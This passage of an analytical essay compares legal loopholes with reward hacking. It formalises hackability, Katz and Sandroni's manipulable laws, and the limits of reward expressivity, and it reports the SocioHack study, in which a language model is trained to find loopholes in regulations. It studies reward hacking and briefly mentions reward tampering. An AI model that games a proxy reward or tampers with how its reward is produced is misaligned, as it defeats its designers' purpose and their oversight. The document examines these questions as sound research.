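The experiment by Liu and colleagues has the same structure, even though they compare regulations to reward functions. During training, the program keeps a list of patches, which are rules that close known loopholes. It uses them to filter plans, and gives no reward to a plan that breaks one. The objective is the actor's payoff, so the program ranks the remaining plans by their outcome for the actor and adds a bonus for beating the best outcome so far. When a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the program writes a new patch against it. In the asset example, giving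 would get a high reward until a patch taxed the giver, and no reward after that.

Constrained reinforcement learning resembles law more closely than a reward function alone does, because designers give the agent both a reward and limits it must respect. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that this only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights. In this setting, a legal loophole corresponds to a mistake in the constraints.

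A drawback of using the payoff as the proxy is that it also counts crimes. Suppose enforcement weakens and the expected penalty for hiding falls from 60 to 30. Hiding is then worth 70 to the family, more than keeping, so the payoff and the purpose score rank that pair in opposite orders too. The definition treats the fraud and the gift alike. The analogy of Bengio and colleagues does the same with tax avoidance and undetected lawbreaking.

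### A loophole as a hack among lawful acts

Hackability is always relative to a set of policies, so we can exclude crimes by admitting only lawful acts to the set. Write u for the actor's payoff and v for the purpose score. A loophole then exists if two lawful acts x and y satisfy

u(y) > u(x) and v(y) < v(x)

The condition holds when x is keeping and y is giving. Hiding cannot meet it, however weak the enforcement is. The formula uses three rankings, while hackability uses two. In the formula, x and y rank equally under the rule, y ranks higher under the actor's interests, and x ranks higher under the purpose.

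The formula is slightly broader than the mismatch account. The mismatch account requires y to be better for the actor than every lawful option that respects the purpose, while the formula requires y to be better than at least one such option, x. The mismatch account also requires the actor to change the feature the rule uses without changing the feature that ought to count. The irresponsible thirty-year-old who orders a whisky satisfies the formula but not this second condition, so a full translation has to include that condition.

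Bhamidipaty and colleagues' correction to the finite-set theorem applies directly to the holder, who has only two lawful acts. If the payoff and the purpose each rank one act above the other, their rankings must be either identical or opposite. With more lawful acts, a partial match is possible, but not if people may randomize among those acts. Loopholes in this sense then disappear only when the payoff and the purpose rank the acts identically, or when one of them ranks all the acts equally.

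Canada's attribution rule produces the first kind of agreement for gifts to a small child. Keeping and giving are now both worth 60 to the family and both bring in 40. If h is the probability of hiding, then

payoff = 60 − 20h and purpose score = 40 − 40h

Both scores fall as h rises, so they rank every lottery the same way. The statute has made them equivalent, and no hack of any kind remains.

The view that principles can override a permission leads to the same result for a different reason. If weighing the principles makes giving unlawful, keeping is the only lawful act, and a set with one member contains no reversals. On the Westminster view, the translation fails because the purpose has no legal standing apart from the words of the statute, so there is nothing for v to measure.

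### Equivalent transactions and ties

The equivalence account judges acts by their substance instead of by the rule's purpose. If keeping and giving change the world in the same way, a true reward that depends only on substance must value them equally. The family's payoffs of 60 and 90 differ, but the true reward is tied, so there is no strict reversal between the two acts. The equivalence that makes the gift a loophole on this account therefore also stops it from being a hack. The true reward is also tied if the rule is meant to tax whoever controls the asset when the income arrives, because keeping and giving then serve the purpose equally well.

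Under the mismatch account, the law treats two acts the same although its purpose distinguishes them, whereas under the equivalence account it treats two acts differently although they are the same in substance. Skalse and colleagues call a reward that only adds distinctions a refinement. Like a simplification, a refinement cannot reverse the order of a pair.

A lottery can again produce a reversal. Suppose the true reward is 40 for both keeping and giving and 0 for hiding. A holder who gives with probability 90% and hides with probability 10% has an expected payoff of 85 and an expected true reward of 36. Keeping has a lower payoff, 60, but a higher true reward, 40. As before, the reversal requires some chance of a crime, so it shows nothing wrong with the gift itself.

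A more natural route to a reversal is cost. Fleischer's company ran slightly worse in Bermuda than it would have in Delaware, and the tax saving made up for it. Suppose the gift uses up k in paperwork and lost time, and let the true reward be the combined wealth of the family and the treasury. Keeping leaves a combined 100, and giving leaves 100 − k. The family's own payoff is 60 from keeping and 90 − k from giving. The two orders are opposite when

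0 < k < 30

In this range the gift makes the family richer but wastes resources overall. Exact equivalence therefore gives a loophole without a hack, whereas the approximate equivalence that Fleischer allows can give both. This result requires a new true reward, total wealth, which measures waste but not whether the rich escape their share of tax, which is another reason someone might object to the gift.

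### The baseline definition

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition needs a baseline, which for a tax rule could be how people ordinarily behave. If 85% of holders keep, 5% give and 10% hide, the average payoff is 59.5 and the average purpose score is 34.5. The payoff counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the purpose score across this population.

For shares k of keeping, g of giving and h of hiding, the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation, is

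−900kg + 800kh + 500gh

Each term in the covariance compares two acts. For keeping and giving, the payoffs differ by 60 − 90 = −30 and the purpose scores by 40 − 10 = 30, so the product is −900. This is the only pair that lowers the covariance. With shares of 85%, 5% and 10%, the weighted terms are −38.25, 68 and 2.5, which sum to 32.25. Dividing by the standard deviations of 9.21 and 13.22 gives a correlation of about 0.265, so the payoff qualifies as a proxy. Giving maximizes the payoff, but its purpose score of 10 is below the baseline's 34.5, so it counts as reward hacking.

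Now suppose that 80% keep, 10% give and 10% hide. The terms become −72, 64 and 5, the covariance is −3, and the correlation is about −0.02. Giving still brings in 10, below the new average of 33, but the payoff no longer counts as a proxy, so the definition no longer classifies the gift as hacking.

With 10% of holders hiding, this change happens once about 9.5% of holders give, so the loophole stops being a hack when enough people use it. If nobody hides, the covariance is −900·k·g, which is negative whenever some holders keep and others give, so the gift is reward hacking only in a society with enough tax fraud. None of the legal accounts makes a loophole depend on how many other people break the law.

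The definition works much better with the rule score as the proxy. The rule score's correlation with the purpose score is about 0.87 in the first population and 0.78 in the second. Keeping and giving both get the highest possible rule score, and giving does worse than the baseline in both populations, so the rule score is hackable. The tie between keeping and giving doesn't count under the pairwise definition, but the baseline definition covers every act tied for the highest score.

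Of the published definitions of hacking, this is the closest to the mismatch account's idea of a loophole, but it has two limits. If everyone obeys the law, the rule score never varies, so it has no correlation with anything. If everyone gives, the baseline is worth 10, so another gift is no worse than usual. The definition also does not explain why anyone would choose giving over the other acts tied for the top, so the motive has to come from the family's payoff.

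### Why manipulable laws and hackable rewards are independent

Katz and Sandroni's definition of manipulability does not translate into hackability under any choice of proxy. Manipulability concerns how a single law's verdicts change from one option set to another, while hackability concerns how two rankings differ on one set of policies, and either can occur without the other.

The asset law is non-manipulable because all its verdicts follow from one ranking, which ties keeping and giving and puts both above hiding. It is still hackable against its purpose if we allow lotteries or count recovered back tax. More generally, any law that follows one ranking and places at least one option above another is hackable against a purpose that ranks those two options in the opposite order. The law remains non-manipulable because changing the purpose does not change the law's verdicts.

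*The Law-Decision Game* (Feddersen, Katz and Sandroni, 2024) gives an example of the opposite combination. A parent would like a teenager not to drink, but prefers drinking at home to drink-driving. The teenager has the reverse preferences. The parent has one punishment, which is strong enough to prevent some choices but not others. For illustration, suppose the teenager values not drinking at 0, drinking at home at 2 and drink-driving at 4, and that the punishment subtracts 3 from the value of whichever choice is punished.

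| Options open to the teenager | What the parent punishes | What the teenager does |
|---|---|---|
| Not drinking, drinking at home | Drinking at home | Does not drink |
| Drinking at home, drink-driving | Drink-driving | Drinks at home |
| Not drinking, drink-driving | Drink-driving | Drives anyway |
| All three | Drink-driving | Drinks at home |

If the parent also punished drinking at home in the last row, the three options would be worth 0, −1 and 1, and the teenager would drive, so the parent does better by permitting drinking at home.

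Drinking at home is illegal in the first row and legal in the last, so this law is manipulable by expansion. But in every row, the parent gets the best result the punishment can achieve. The law never permits one act while punishing another in the same row that the parent likes better, so the rule score and the parent's ranking are unhackable on the acts in each option set.

The example also weakens one of Katz and Sandroni's arguments. They suggest that when a law follows no single ranking, it is hard to identify an overall goal that a manoeuvre defeats. The parent's law follows no single ranking because punishment is limited, but the parent has a consistent goal and has chosen the best law for it. Feddersen and colleagues suggest that real laws may work this way. Strikes might be legal even where lawmakers dislike them, because a ban would fail to stop workers from striking and might push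 them towards something lawmakers like less.

A self-defence law can match its purpose in every case for a different reason. Suppose the purpose is to allow killing only when the alternative is a serious risk of death. The law in *The (Non) Economic Properties of the Law* permits killing in exactly those cases, although removing an escape route can make an illegal killing legal. The purpose depends on which options are available, whereas the parent's ranking stays the same.

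### Option sets as states

The independence result applies to one option set at a time, but a teenager might be able to choose between option sets. Without the car keys, the teenager does not drink and gets 0. With the keys, the teenager may drink at home and gets 2. The teenager therefore gains by fetching the keys, even with no intention of driving.

Reinforcement learning can represent this move by including the available options in the state, so that an action can change which options are available next. The rule score becomes R(s, a), which is 1 if act a is lawful in state s and 0 otherwise. Drinking at home scores 0 in the state without keys and 1 in the state with them. Reward functions routinely give the same action different rewards in different states, so the conflict with a single ranking disappears. Manipulation then means moving to a state where the same act is lawful.

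Suppose fetching the keys is lawful, and compare two policies. The parent's first choice, leaving the keys alone and not drinking, is worth 0 to the teenager. The parent's second choice, fetching the keys and drinking at home, is worth 2 to the teenager. Both policies are lawful at every step, and the teenager and the parent rank them in opposite orders. Once the model includes moves between option sets, the manipulation becomes a hack among lawful policies, which is the definition of a loophole given above.

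In the asset example, the state can record who owns the asset. While the holder owns it, the family is not allowed to have the relative report the income and pay 10. The gift is lawful, and it leads to a state in which the relative owns the asset and the same tax return is lawful. The original list of three acts combined the transfer and the tax return into one act, "give", so nothing in the example could be manipulated under Katz and Sandroni's main definition.

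Adding the option set to the state may seem too easy a solution. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the same device in theories of individual choice. In one of their cases, from Amartya Sen, a polite person takes the medium piece of cake when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small piece when offered only the small and the medium. This breaks property α, the condition that also rules out manipulation by expansion. A defender can describe each piece together with what it leaves for the other person. Taking the medium piece and leaving only the small one is then a different option from taking the medium piece and leaving both the small and the large. This removes the violation, but only because the two sets no longer share any options, so property α no longer restricts how choices from one relate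 to choices from the other. Baccelli and Mongin consider this kind of success logically trivial. They ask whether a redescription still achieves anything once it is developed with the tools of decision theory.

Relabelling alone would fail that test for law because it leaves people's incentives unchanged, as Katz and Sandroni replied to critics who would split the options. The state model adds the routes between option sets and the value of a whole sequence of acts. This does not make the law any harder to manipulate, but it lets us ask whether a particular manipulation benefits the actor and whether it harms the law's purpose. Katz and Sandroni's definition leaves out both questions.

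The state can also include history, as anti-evasion rules require. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its rewards. In principle, a reward function could prohibit all tampering if the state captured its effects. In both fields, however, someone still has to decide which histories to penalize. Katz and Sandroni's strict laws, the only ones that nobody can evade, avoid that decision by ignoring the state altogether:

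R(s, a) = v(a)

In the asset case, a strict law would have to treat the relative's tax return the same way no matter who owns the asset. It would either let the relative report the holder's income or forbid the relative from reporting income from the relative's own asset.

A legislature can take the less drastic step of prohibiting the move. Katz and Sandroni's model of evasion includes only the option sets that a person can lawfully select. If the parent forbids the teenager to touch the car keys, and can enforce the ban, the state with keys is no longer available. But the ban would also cover a teenager who needs the car to get to work, so the new rule would have its own mismatch between wording and purpose.

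### Where the two impossibility results come from

Katz and Sandroni proved that reasonable laws are manipulable, and Skalse and colleagues proved that imperfect proxies are hackable on large sets of policies. The proofs draw on different assumptions, so the similarity of the results does not show that one theorem lies behind both.

The legal result depends on verdicts that no single ranking of the options can generate, so it doesn't apply to a law that follows a single ranking. Respect for autonomy and responsiveness to harm are enough to produce verdicts of this kind, as are two doctrines that combine badly. The proof needs only three options, doesn't require anyone to randomize, and doesn't refer to a purpose.

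In the machine-learning result, each reward already follows a single ranking. Hackability arises because values are linear in visit counts and the set of policies includes every small change in probabilities. Without such a set, two rewards can be neither equivalent nor hackable, as with the rule score and the purpose score on the three acts of keeping, giving and hiding.

Solving one problem therefore leaves the other in place. A legislature could end manipulation by replacing its laws with one master list of options, but people could still exploit differences between the list and what the legislature wanted. Conversely, restricting a robot to a few fixed policies may make its proxy safe. A similar restriction would not help the law of duress, because the man threatened with burns already has only three options and does not choose among them at random.

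How much each result matters in practice also depends on whether the agent randomizes. Many learning agents do, so they might adopt the policies described by reversals that involve lotteries. Taxpayers seldom decide at random whether to commit fraud. For individual people, the theorem about lotteries therefore matters little in practice, and the important reversal is the one between the family's payoff and the purpose score.

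### Verdicts on the gift

The table applies each definition to giving the asset away. Unless otherwise noted in a row, the purpose is to tax whoever controlled the asset when the choice was made, and no court or tax authority later reclassifies the gift.

| Definition | Does giving count as a loophole or a hack? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between rule and purpose | Yes | A purpose of taxing whoever controls the asset when the income arrives |
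| Different treatment of equivalent transactions | Yes | Treating the holder's loss of control as a change of substance |
| Manipulable law, with three acts | No | Including the move from one owner to another |
| Westminster view | No, the gift is simply permitted | A new statute could tax the gift, but would not make it a loophole |
| Atypical wrong | No, the gift is unlawful if the principle prevails | Institutional principles that outweigh the principle against the gift |
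| Hackable pair: rule score and purpose score | No, keeping and giving tie on the rule score | Lotteries, or counting recovered back tax |
| Hackable pair: payoff and purpose score | Yes | Taxing keeping and giving equally |
| Hackable pair: payoff and substance | No, keeping and giving tie in substance | Lotteries, or a gift that wastes some resources |
| Baseline definition, with the rule score as proxy | Yes | A population in which nobody hides, or everybody gives |
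| Baseline definition, with the payoff as proxy | Yes if 85% keep, 5% give and 10% hide | A shift to 80%, 10% and 10% |

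## Does the law have a purpose that can play the part of the true reward?

Hackability compares a proxy with a true reward, so it cannot apply where no true reward exists. The asset example gave the tax rule a purpose, to tax whoever controlled the asset at the moment of choice, and scored keeping the asset at 40 and giving it away at 10. Many legal theorists doubt that a legislature has purposes of this kind. If they are right, the gift cannot be a hack, because the rule has no such purpose for it to defeat.

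Machine-learning papers usually assume that a true reward exists. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines it as a function expressing the designer's preferences over outcomes and assumes it is too complex to write down exactly. Some researchers have asked whether a designer's goal must have that form.

### Whether a legislature can intend anything

The American legal scholar Max Radin attacked the idea of legislative intent in "Statutory Interpretation" (1930). According to MacCallum, in *Legislative Intent* (1966), Radin argued that a genuine intent behind a statute is rare at best, and that the records of the legislature's proceedings could not reveal it. James Landis replied at once that "intent" can mean either how the legislators expected people to understand their words or what they hoped the statute would achieve. Landis thought that intent in the first sense,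 and apparently in the second, is an ordinary feature of lawmaking, and that the records show it when it exists.

A true reward corresponds to the second sense. To explain the difference, MacCallum imagines a legislature with only one member, who can fail in two ways. People may not understand the statute's words as the lawmaker expected, or they may understand and obey them as expected without producing the result the lawmaker wanted. On the mismatch account, a loophole is a failure of the second kind. When the holder gives the asset away, everyone can agree about who owns it and who owes the tax, but the lawmaker was wrong about what people would do. MacCallum points out that a court that always reads the words so as to achieve the purpose is refusing to consider that the lawmaker may have made such a mistake.

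Radin's followers stopped talking about intent but still talked about the "purposes", "policies" and "objectives" of statutes. MacCallum objects that none of them showed why Radin's arguments against intent don't also apply to these terms, so the change of wording does not answer those arguments.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle used voting theory to argue for a similar scepticism in "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992). Each member of a legislature may have a consistent aim, but majority voting does not always combine these aims into one consistent ranking. For example, the law school faculty that voted on fines for late marking had no overall ranking for the procrastinator's manoeuvre to defeat.

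This shows that a legislature may lack a ranking, but not that it always does. Cycles arise only when legislators disagree in a particular way. If most legislators want to tax whoever controls an asset and differ only about the rate, they can still share a view about gifts.

Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, agrees that legislative intent is a fiction but rejects the usual explanation that members' intentions are hard to combine. He argues that a group can have an intention despite that difficulty, but that Congress lacks the kind of delegation found in a corporation. If so, the company in Bengio and colleagues' analogy could have a purpose while the legislature that regulates it has none. *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* dismisses the whole objection as "cheap intent skepticism". It argues that Congress does make decisions, and that looking for its intent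 means looking for the meaning of those decisions in their legislative context, which doesn't require finding a thought that all the members shared.

### Purposes attributed to a reasonable legislature

Henry Hart and Albert Sacks gave judges a way to use a statute's purpose without making any claim about what legislators had in mind. In their teaching materials, *The Legal Process* (1958), they advise a judge to assume, unless the contrary is clear, that reasonable people passed the statute in pursuit of reasonable aims. The judge then attributes to the statute the purpose that such people would have had. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, points out that this school agrees with the sceptics that a body like Congress has no actual intention about most of the hard questions that reach the courts.

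The method can supply a purpose score for the asset example, but two judges who follow it may score the same gift differently. One might reason that sensible legislators tax owners because owners usually control and enjoy the income, so a gift inside a family that shares its money defeats the tax's purpose. Another might think that sensible legislators wanted a rule that officials could apply by checking a register, and accepted that such a rule would allow some family gifts.

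The interpreter therefore helps create this kind of purpose. It can still count as a true reward in the formal sense, because the definition of hackability does not specify where the ranking comes from. But two people can then agree on every fact about the statute's history and still disagree about whether an act is a hack.

### One provision at a time

Katz and Sandroni doubt appeals to an overall purpose because they see no single ranking behind the law, not because legislators disagree, so their doubts would apply even to a single lawmaker. In American company law, for example, many states forbid a company to reimburse an officer who is held liable for breaching duties to the company, but often let it buy insurance that covers the same liability. The insurer has sometimes been the company's own subsidiary. Scholars have looked for a purpose behind this distinction, and some suggest that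 insurers monitor officers. Katz and Sandroni think the distinction may have no function. When no single ranking generates the law, a legal path and an illegal path can lead to the same outcome.

One reply is that a single provision can have a clear purpose even if the whole system has none. The model gives this some support, because it assumes that each doctrine, taken alone, has a single ranking that generates its verdicts. But Katz and Sandroni assume this to strengthen their theorem, and they don't present it as a finding about real doctrines. A ranking that generates verdicts is also different from a purpose, as the parent's law on drinking showed.

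A provision may also have several aims. The law that makes firms with fifty or more employees report injuries promotes safety, while its exemption spares small firms the paperwork. Suppose a firm of sixty splits in two to escape reporting, which saves paperwork worth 6. The split does a net harm of 4 if the lost report was worth 10, but a net good of 1 if it was worth 5. To tell whether splitting or reporting better serves the law's purpose, we need to know how the legislature would have weighed the two aims, as well as what they are.

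Often a rough ranking is enough, and legislative history is much more likely to support a ranking than specific numbers. When the family's payoff is the proxy, for example, calling the gift a hack requires knowing only that the legislature would prefer keeping to giving. The figures 40 and 10 matter only when lotteries are involved.

### Goals that no reward can express

Reinforcement learning researchers also debate whether every goal can be expressed as a reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of some reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current step and not on the history, can always express the task a designer has in mind. They considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies,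 as a partial ranking of policies, or as a partial ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions.

A Markov reward cannot express every task. For each of the three kinds of task, some task in some environment provably has no suitable Markov reward. One example is requiring a robot on a grid to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

A smaller example shows why. A delivery robot makes one trip in the morning and one in the evening, and on each trip it takes the left or the right road. Its owner wants it to use a different road each time, so the acceptable policies are LR and RL. Let m and e be the rewards for each road in the morning and evening, with any discount included. Then

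J(LR) + J(RL) = m_L + e_R + m_R + e_L = J(LL) + J(RR)

The acceptable policies have the same combined value as the unacceptable ones, so they cannot both be worth more than both of the others.

Suppose a reward never puts an unacceptable policy above an acceptable one. Since the two sums are equal, all four policies must then tie, and the reward is trivial. Every non-trivial Markov reward therefore reverses the owner's preference between some two policies, which makes it hackable even if the robot never randomizes. Skalse and colleagues' more hopeful theorem about finite sets of policies does not apply here, because it assumes that the true goal is itself a reward.

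Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every environment, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers also found an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This result is relevant to legislation because a law applies one text to people in many situations.

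A goal that consists of one target policy is easier to express. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) assigns a reward of +1 to each action the target policy would take and −1 to any other. The target policy is then optimal, though so are policies that differ from it only in situations that never arise.

### Conditions for a goal to be a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. It shows that a Markov reward can represent such a preference if and only if the preference meets five conditions. In the table, the example of justice and mercy comes from the paper, and the other legal examples are illustrations.

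| Condition | What it requires | A legal aim that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good | Justice and mercy, if they cannot be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The cyclic preferences of a majority |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change their order | A limit on average pollution |
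| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B | A duty that no other benefit can outweigh |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories may weaken the preference between them but cannot reverse it | Denying self-defence to someone who earlier blocked an escape route |

When all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

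u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), which can vary from step to step, discounts the rest.

The first four conditions are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard conditions for expected utility. A goal that meets only these still has a reward, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it. Designers can often fix this by recording more of the past, as anti-evasion rules do. If the delivery robot's state includes the road it took in the morning, a Markov reward can be higher when it takes the other road in the evening.

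The other conditions are harder to repair when they fail. Suppose a regulator wants as much factory output as possible while keeping average pollution at or below 10.

| Plan | Average output | Average pollution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 5 |
| A or C, by coin toss | 35 | 7.5 |
| B or C, by coin toss | 50 | 10 |

The regulator prefers A to B, because B exceeds the limit. When each plan is mixed with C, both mixtures are within the limit, so the regulator prefers the one containing B, which produces more. This reversal violates independence, so no reward can represent the regulator's goal. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies the argument to living things, whose needs are often minimums they have to meet. Many statutes also require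 officials to pursue one aim within a limit set by another.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that expressing a goal as a reward rules out values that can't be compared or measured on a common scale. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which a reward can express three classes of task: those with several objectives, those that involve attitudes to risk, and those that depend on what the agent could do as well as what it does. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat a reward function as a notation whose meaning is the preference it stands for, so two functions with different numbers can mean the same thing. They suspect that researchers have worked out only a small part of how rewards and preferences can be connected.

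### When many people supply the preferences

Developers often train a chatbot's reward on many people's judgements, so they face a version of Shepsle's problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers to one prompt. Two-thirds of judgements favour the first answer over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first.

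In the standard model, the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one answer to another equals the difference between the two rewards. Odds of two to one give ln 2, or about 0.69, for each comparison. But the differences around the cycle must cancel:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 0, whereas the judgements require 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08

No reward fits all three comparisons. The closest fit gives the answers equal rewards, which predicts an even split, but people divided two to one.

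Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed reward model can make the problem worse. A crude model treats some different answers as the same, which loses information and hides disagreement. A finer model separates those answers and exposes more cycles. In experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. More detailed statements of legislative purpose may likewise expose more disagreement. Nearly every legislator can agree that taxes should be fair, but far fewer would agree about who should pay the tax after a gift between relatives.

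### Later amendments as evidence of purpose

A researcher who wants to measure loopholes needs some evidence of purpose, whatever the theorists conclude. Liu and colleagues, who trained a language model on simulated regulations, used later amendments as that evidence. If the authorities changed a rule to stop a practice, the researchers counted the practice as a loophole in the old rule. Of the 72 environments in their benchmark, SocioHack, 32 are historical, 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and 20 retell those in invented worlds.

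The trained model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the rule, the scoring rubric and a list of patches against its own earlier successful plans. It writes six plans per round for ten rounds in each environment. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, turns each plan into a list of actions, works out their consequences from fixed instructions and calculates the score. The real amendments stay hidden until the evaluation, when Gemini-3-flash judges whether each plan exploits the weakness that an amendment closed.

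Recall is the share of real amendments that at least one plan matches, and precision is the share of plans that match a real amendment. The results for the 32 historical environments were:

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Untrained model, all plans written in one batch | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Evolutionary search, which combines and alters plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
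| Untrained model, prompted again after each patch | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Training had no such advantage in the invented environments. Its recall on the planted loopholes was 51.95%, compared with 52.39% for evolutionary search. On the fictional versions, its recall was 52.10%, compared with 60.60% for the single batch from the untrained model.

To check the judge, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and historical amendments, and a third settled their disagreements. The judge's label matched the final one on 93 pairs, a kappa of 0.86 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). In three of the seven errors, the judge labelled a plan as exploiting a weakness when the plan only did what the amendment required. For example, one plan removed the pre-ticked consent boxes that the amendment banned. The two people disagreed on 17 pairs even though they had the amendment's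 text, which suggests that deciding what an amendment was meant to stop takes some judgement.

Even if the judge is accurate, an amendment may not reveal the purpose of the earlier law, because the legislature may simply have changed its policy. The evidence also varies, as in Liu and colleagues' case study of American law on generic drugs. The first restriction to emerge in training matched a 2003 statute limiting how long patent lawsuits can delay a generic drug. The next ones matched a 2013 Supreme Court decision that exposed certain settlements between drug companies to antitrust law. Later ones resembled bills that Congress had not passed.

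The 2003 statute is fair evidence that Congress thought its earlier rule had not worked as intended. The 2013 decision applied a different body of law, so it is weaker evidence of the drug statute's purpose. The unpassed bills are equally consistent with Congress failing to close a loophole and with Congress being content with the practice. Some of the historical environments are based on private rules, such as an airline's ticket contract and the National Basketball Association's salary cap. An amendment to the ticket contract shows what the airline wanted, which may be the opposite of what its passengers or the public wanted.

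The method can also miss loopholes. Suppose someone built an environment from the asset example by removing Canada's attribution rule. A plan to give the asset to a small child would match the removed rule. A plan to give it to an adult child would not match any removed rule, so it would lower the model's precision even if the legislature would have objected to it just as much.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that amendments cover only the weaknesses that regulators noticed. After removing near-duplicates, they found that 12.8% of the trained model's plans in the historical environments matched no amendment. They call this share the "novel true positive rate". The term implies that these plans are loopholes, but some may be ordinary planning that the rule-makers were happy to allow. They also recommend that legal experts check any proposed loophole before anyone acts on it. Where no amendment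 exists, an expert would have to decide what the rule was for, much as Hart and Sacks asked judges to do.

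## Does it matter why the actor did it?

Under many tax laws, the authorities may treat two identical gifts differently if the givers had different reasons. The result then depends on the actor's purpose as well as the rule's purpose. The formal definitions of hackability contain no condition about the actor's reasons.

### Main-purpose tests

Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive, *Council Directive (EU) 2016/1164* (2016), sets a general rule on company tax. A member state must ignore an arrangement if obtaining a tax advantage was "the main purpose or one of the main purposes", the advantage "defeats the object or purpose of the applicable tax law", and the arrangement is "not genuine". An arrangement is not genuine to the extent that it lacks "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality". According to the European Commission's *Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive* page,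 every member state must apply the directive's measures as a minimum.

The "main purposes" condition concerns the actor. The "object or purpose" condition concerns the rule, as the mismatch account does, and the condition about whether the arrangement is genuine is close to the equivalence account's focus on substance. None of these conditions is enough on its own. For example, a saver who pays into a pension only for the tax relief is plainly trying to save tax, but the advantage doesn't defeat the rule's object or purpose.

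The EU Court of Justice considered nearly identical wording in *Nordcurrent* (April 2025), a case on the Parent-Subsidiary Directive, which exempts certain dividends from tax. Kluwer Tax Blog's *The new common anti-abuse rule in the EU Parent-Subsidiary Directive* (2015) quotes the directive's wording. According to an opinion statement by CFE, an association of European tax advisers, the court required both a non-genuine arrangement and an intention to obtain an advantage that defeats the directive. A tax authority therefore cannot refuse the exemption merely by showing that a subsidiary is not genuine. IBFD's *The substance game* (2025) adds that the Lithuanian parent company had paid more tax by having its subsidiary in Britain, where the rate was higher. The court held that this counts when deciding whether a tax advantage was a main purpose.

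The OECD's model tax treaty contains a looser version, the principal purpose test, which *The Signalling Function of Article 29(9) of the OECD Model* quotes in full. To deny a treaty benefit, a tax authority needs only to find it "reasonable to conclude" that obtaining the benefit was "one of the principal purposes" of the transaction. There is an exception if someone establishes that granting the benefit would accord with the object and purpose of the treaty provisions. More than 100 countries have signed the convention that adds the test to existing treaties, and the convention covers about 1,950 treaties, but Bloomberg Tax's *Courts Worldwide Diverge in Applying the Principal Purpose Test* (2024) found few precedents on how to apply the test. American law has a counterpart in the subjective half of its economic substance test.

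### Buell's argument for examining the actor's mind

Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, argues that courts should identify evasive actors by examining their state of mind, as some doctrines of good faith already require. The argument mainly concerns criminal and company law. People can learn from a law that imposes penalties how to change their conduct just enough to escape them. If legislators leave the evaders alone, much of the harmful activity may shift to conduct just outside the rule. If they keep adding narrow rules, the evaders may keep finding ways around them. A broad standard catches people who do not deserve punishment and gives officials too much discretion.

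In an earlier article, *Novel Criminal Fraud*, Buell described the same method in fraud cases. When a court has to decide whether a new commercial practice is fraud, it often looks for "consciousness of wrongdoing" at the time of the act.

Because the method looks at what a person planned, it applies however early the planning began. This is an advantage over the anti-evasion rules that Katz and Sandroni discuss, which people can get around by preparing earlier.

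Economists have also placed the condition on the person. In a model by Ayotte, Friedman and Smith, a seller may deliver the promised quality but break a technical term of the contract. Ordinary buyers let this pass, but "opportunists", who know all their legal entitlements, sue. Their presence can undermine an otherwise beneficial arrangement.

However, an actor can have the awareness without the purpose. A father may know that a gift will cut the family's tax, and even suspect that the legislature would object, yet make it only because his daughter needs the money. He has the awareness that interests Buell but may lack the purpose that Article 6 requires.

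### Declared and inner intention in rabbinic law

"Intention" can also mean what a person declares or what they privately have in mind. Stein (2014), in *Rabbinic Legal Loopholes*, traces a shift in ancient Jewish law from the first meaning towards the second. She studied *ha'arama* ("cunning"), a word the rabbis used for several dozen legal dodges. She later published a book on the subject, *Circumventing the Law*, under the name Stein Hain.

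In one case, an animal and its young fall into a pit on a festival. The owner may lift an animal out to slaughter it for food, but not merely to rescue it, and biblical law forbids slaughtering both on the same day. Rabbi Eliezer says to lift out one animal, slaughter it, and feed the other in the pit. Rabbi Joshua tells the owner to lift out the first "in order to slaughter it", leave it alive, and then use cunning to lift out the second. The Palestinian Talmud's version permits this even if the owner never planned to slaughter either animal.

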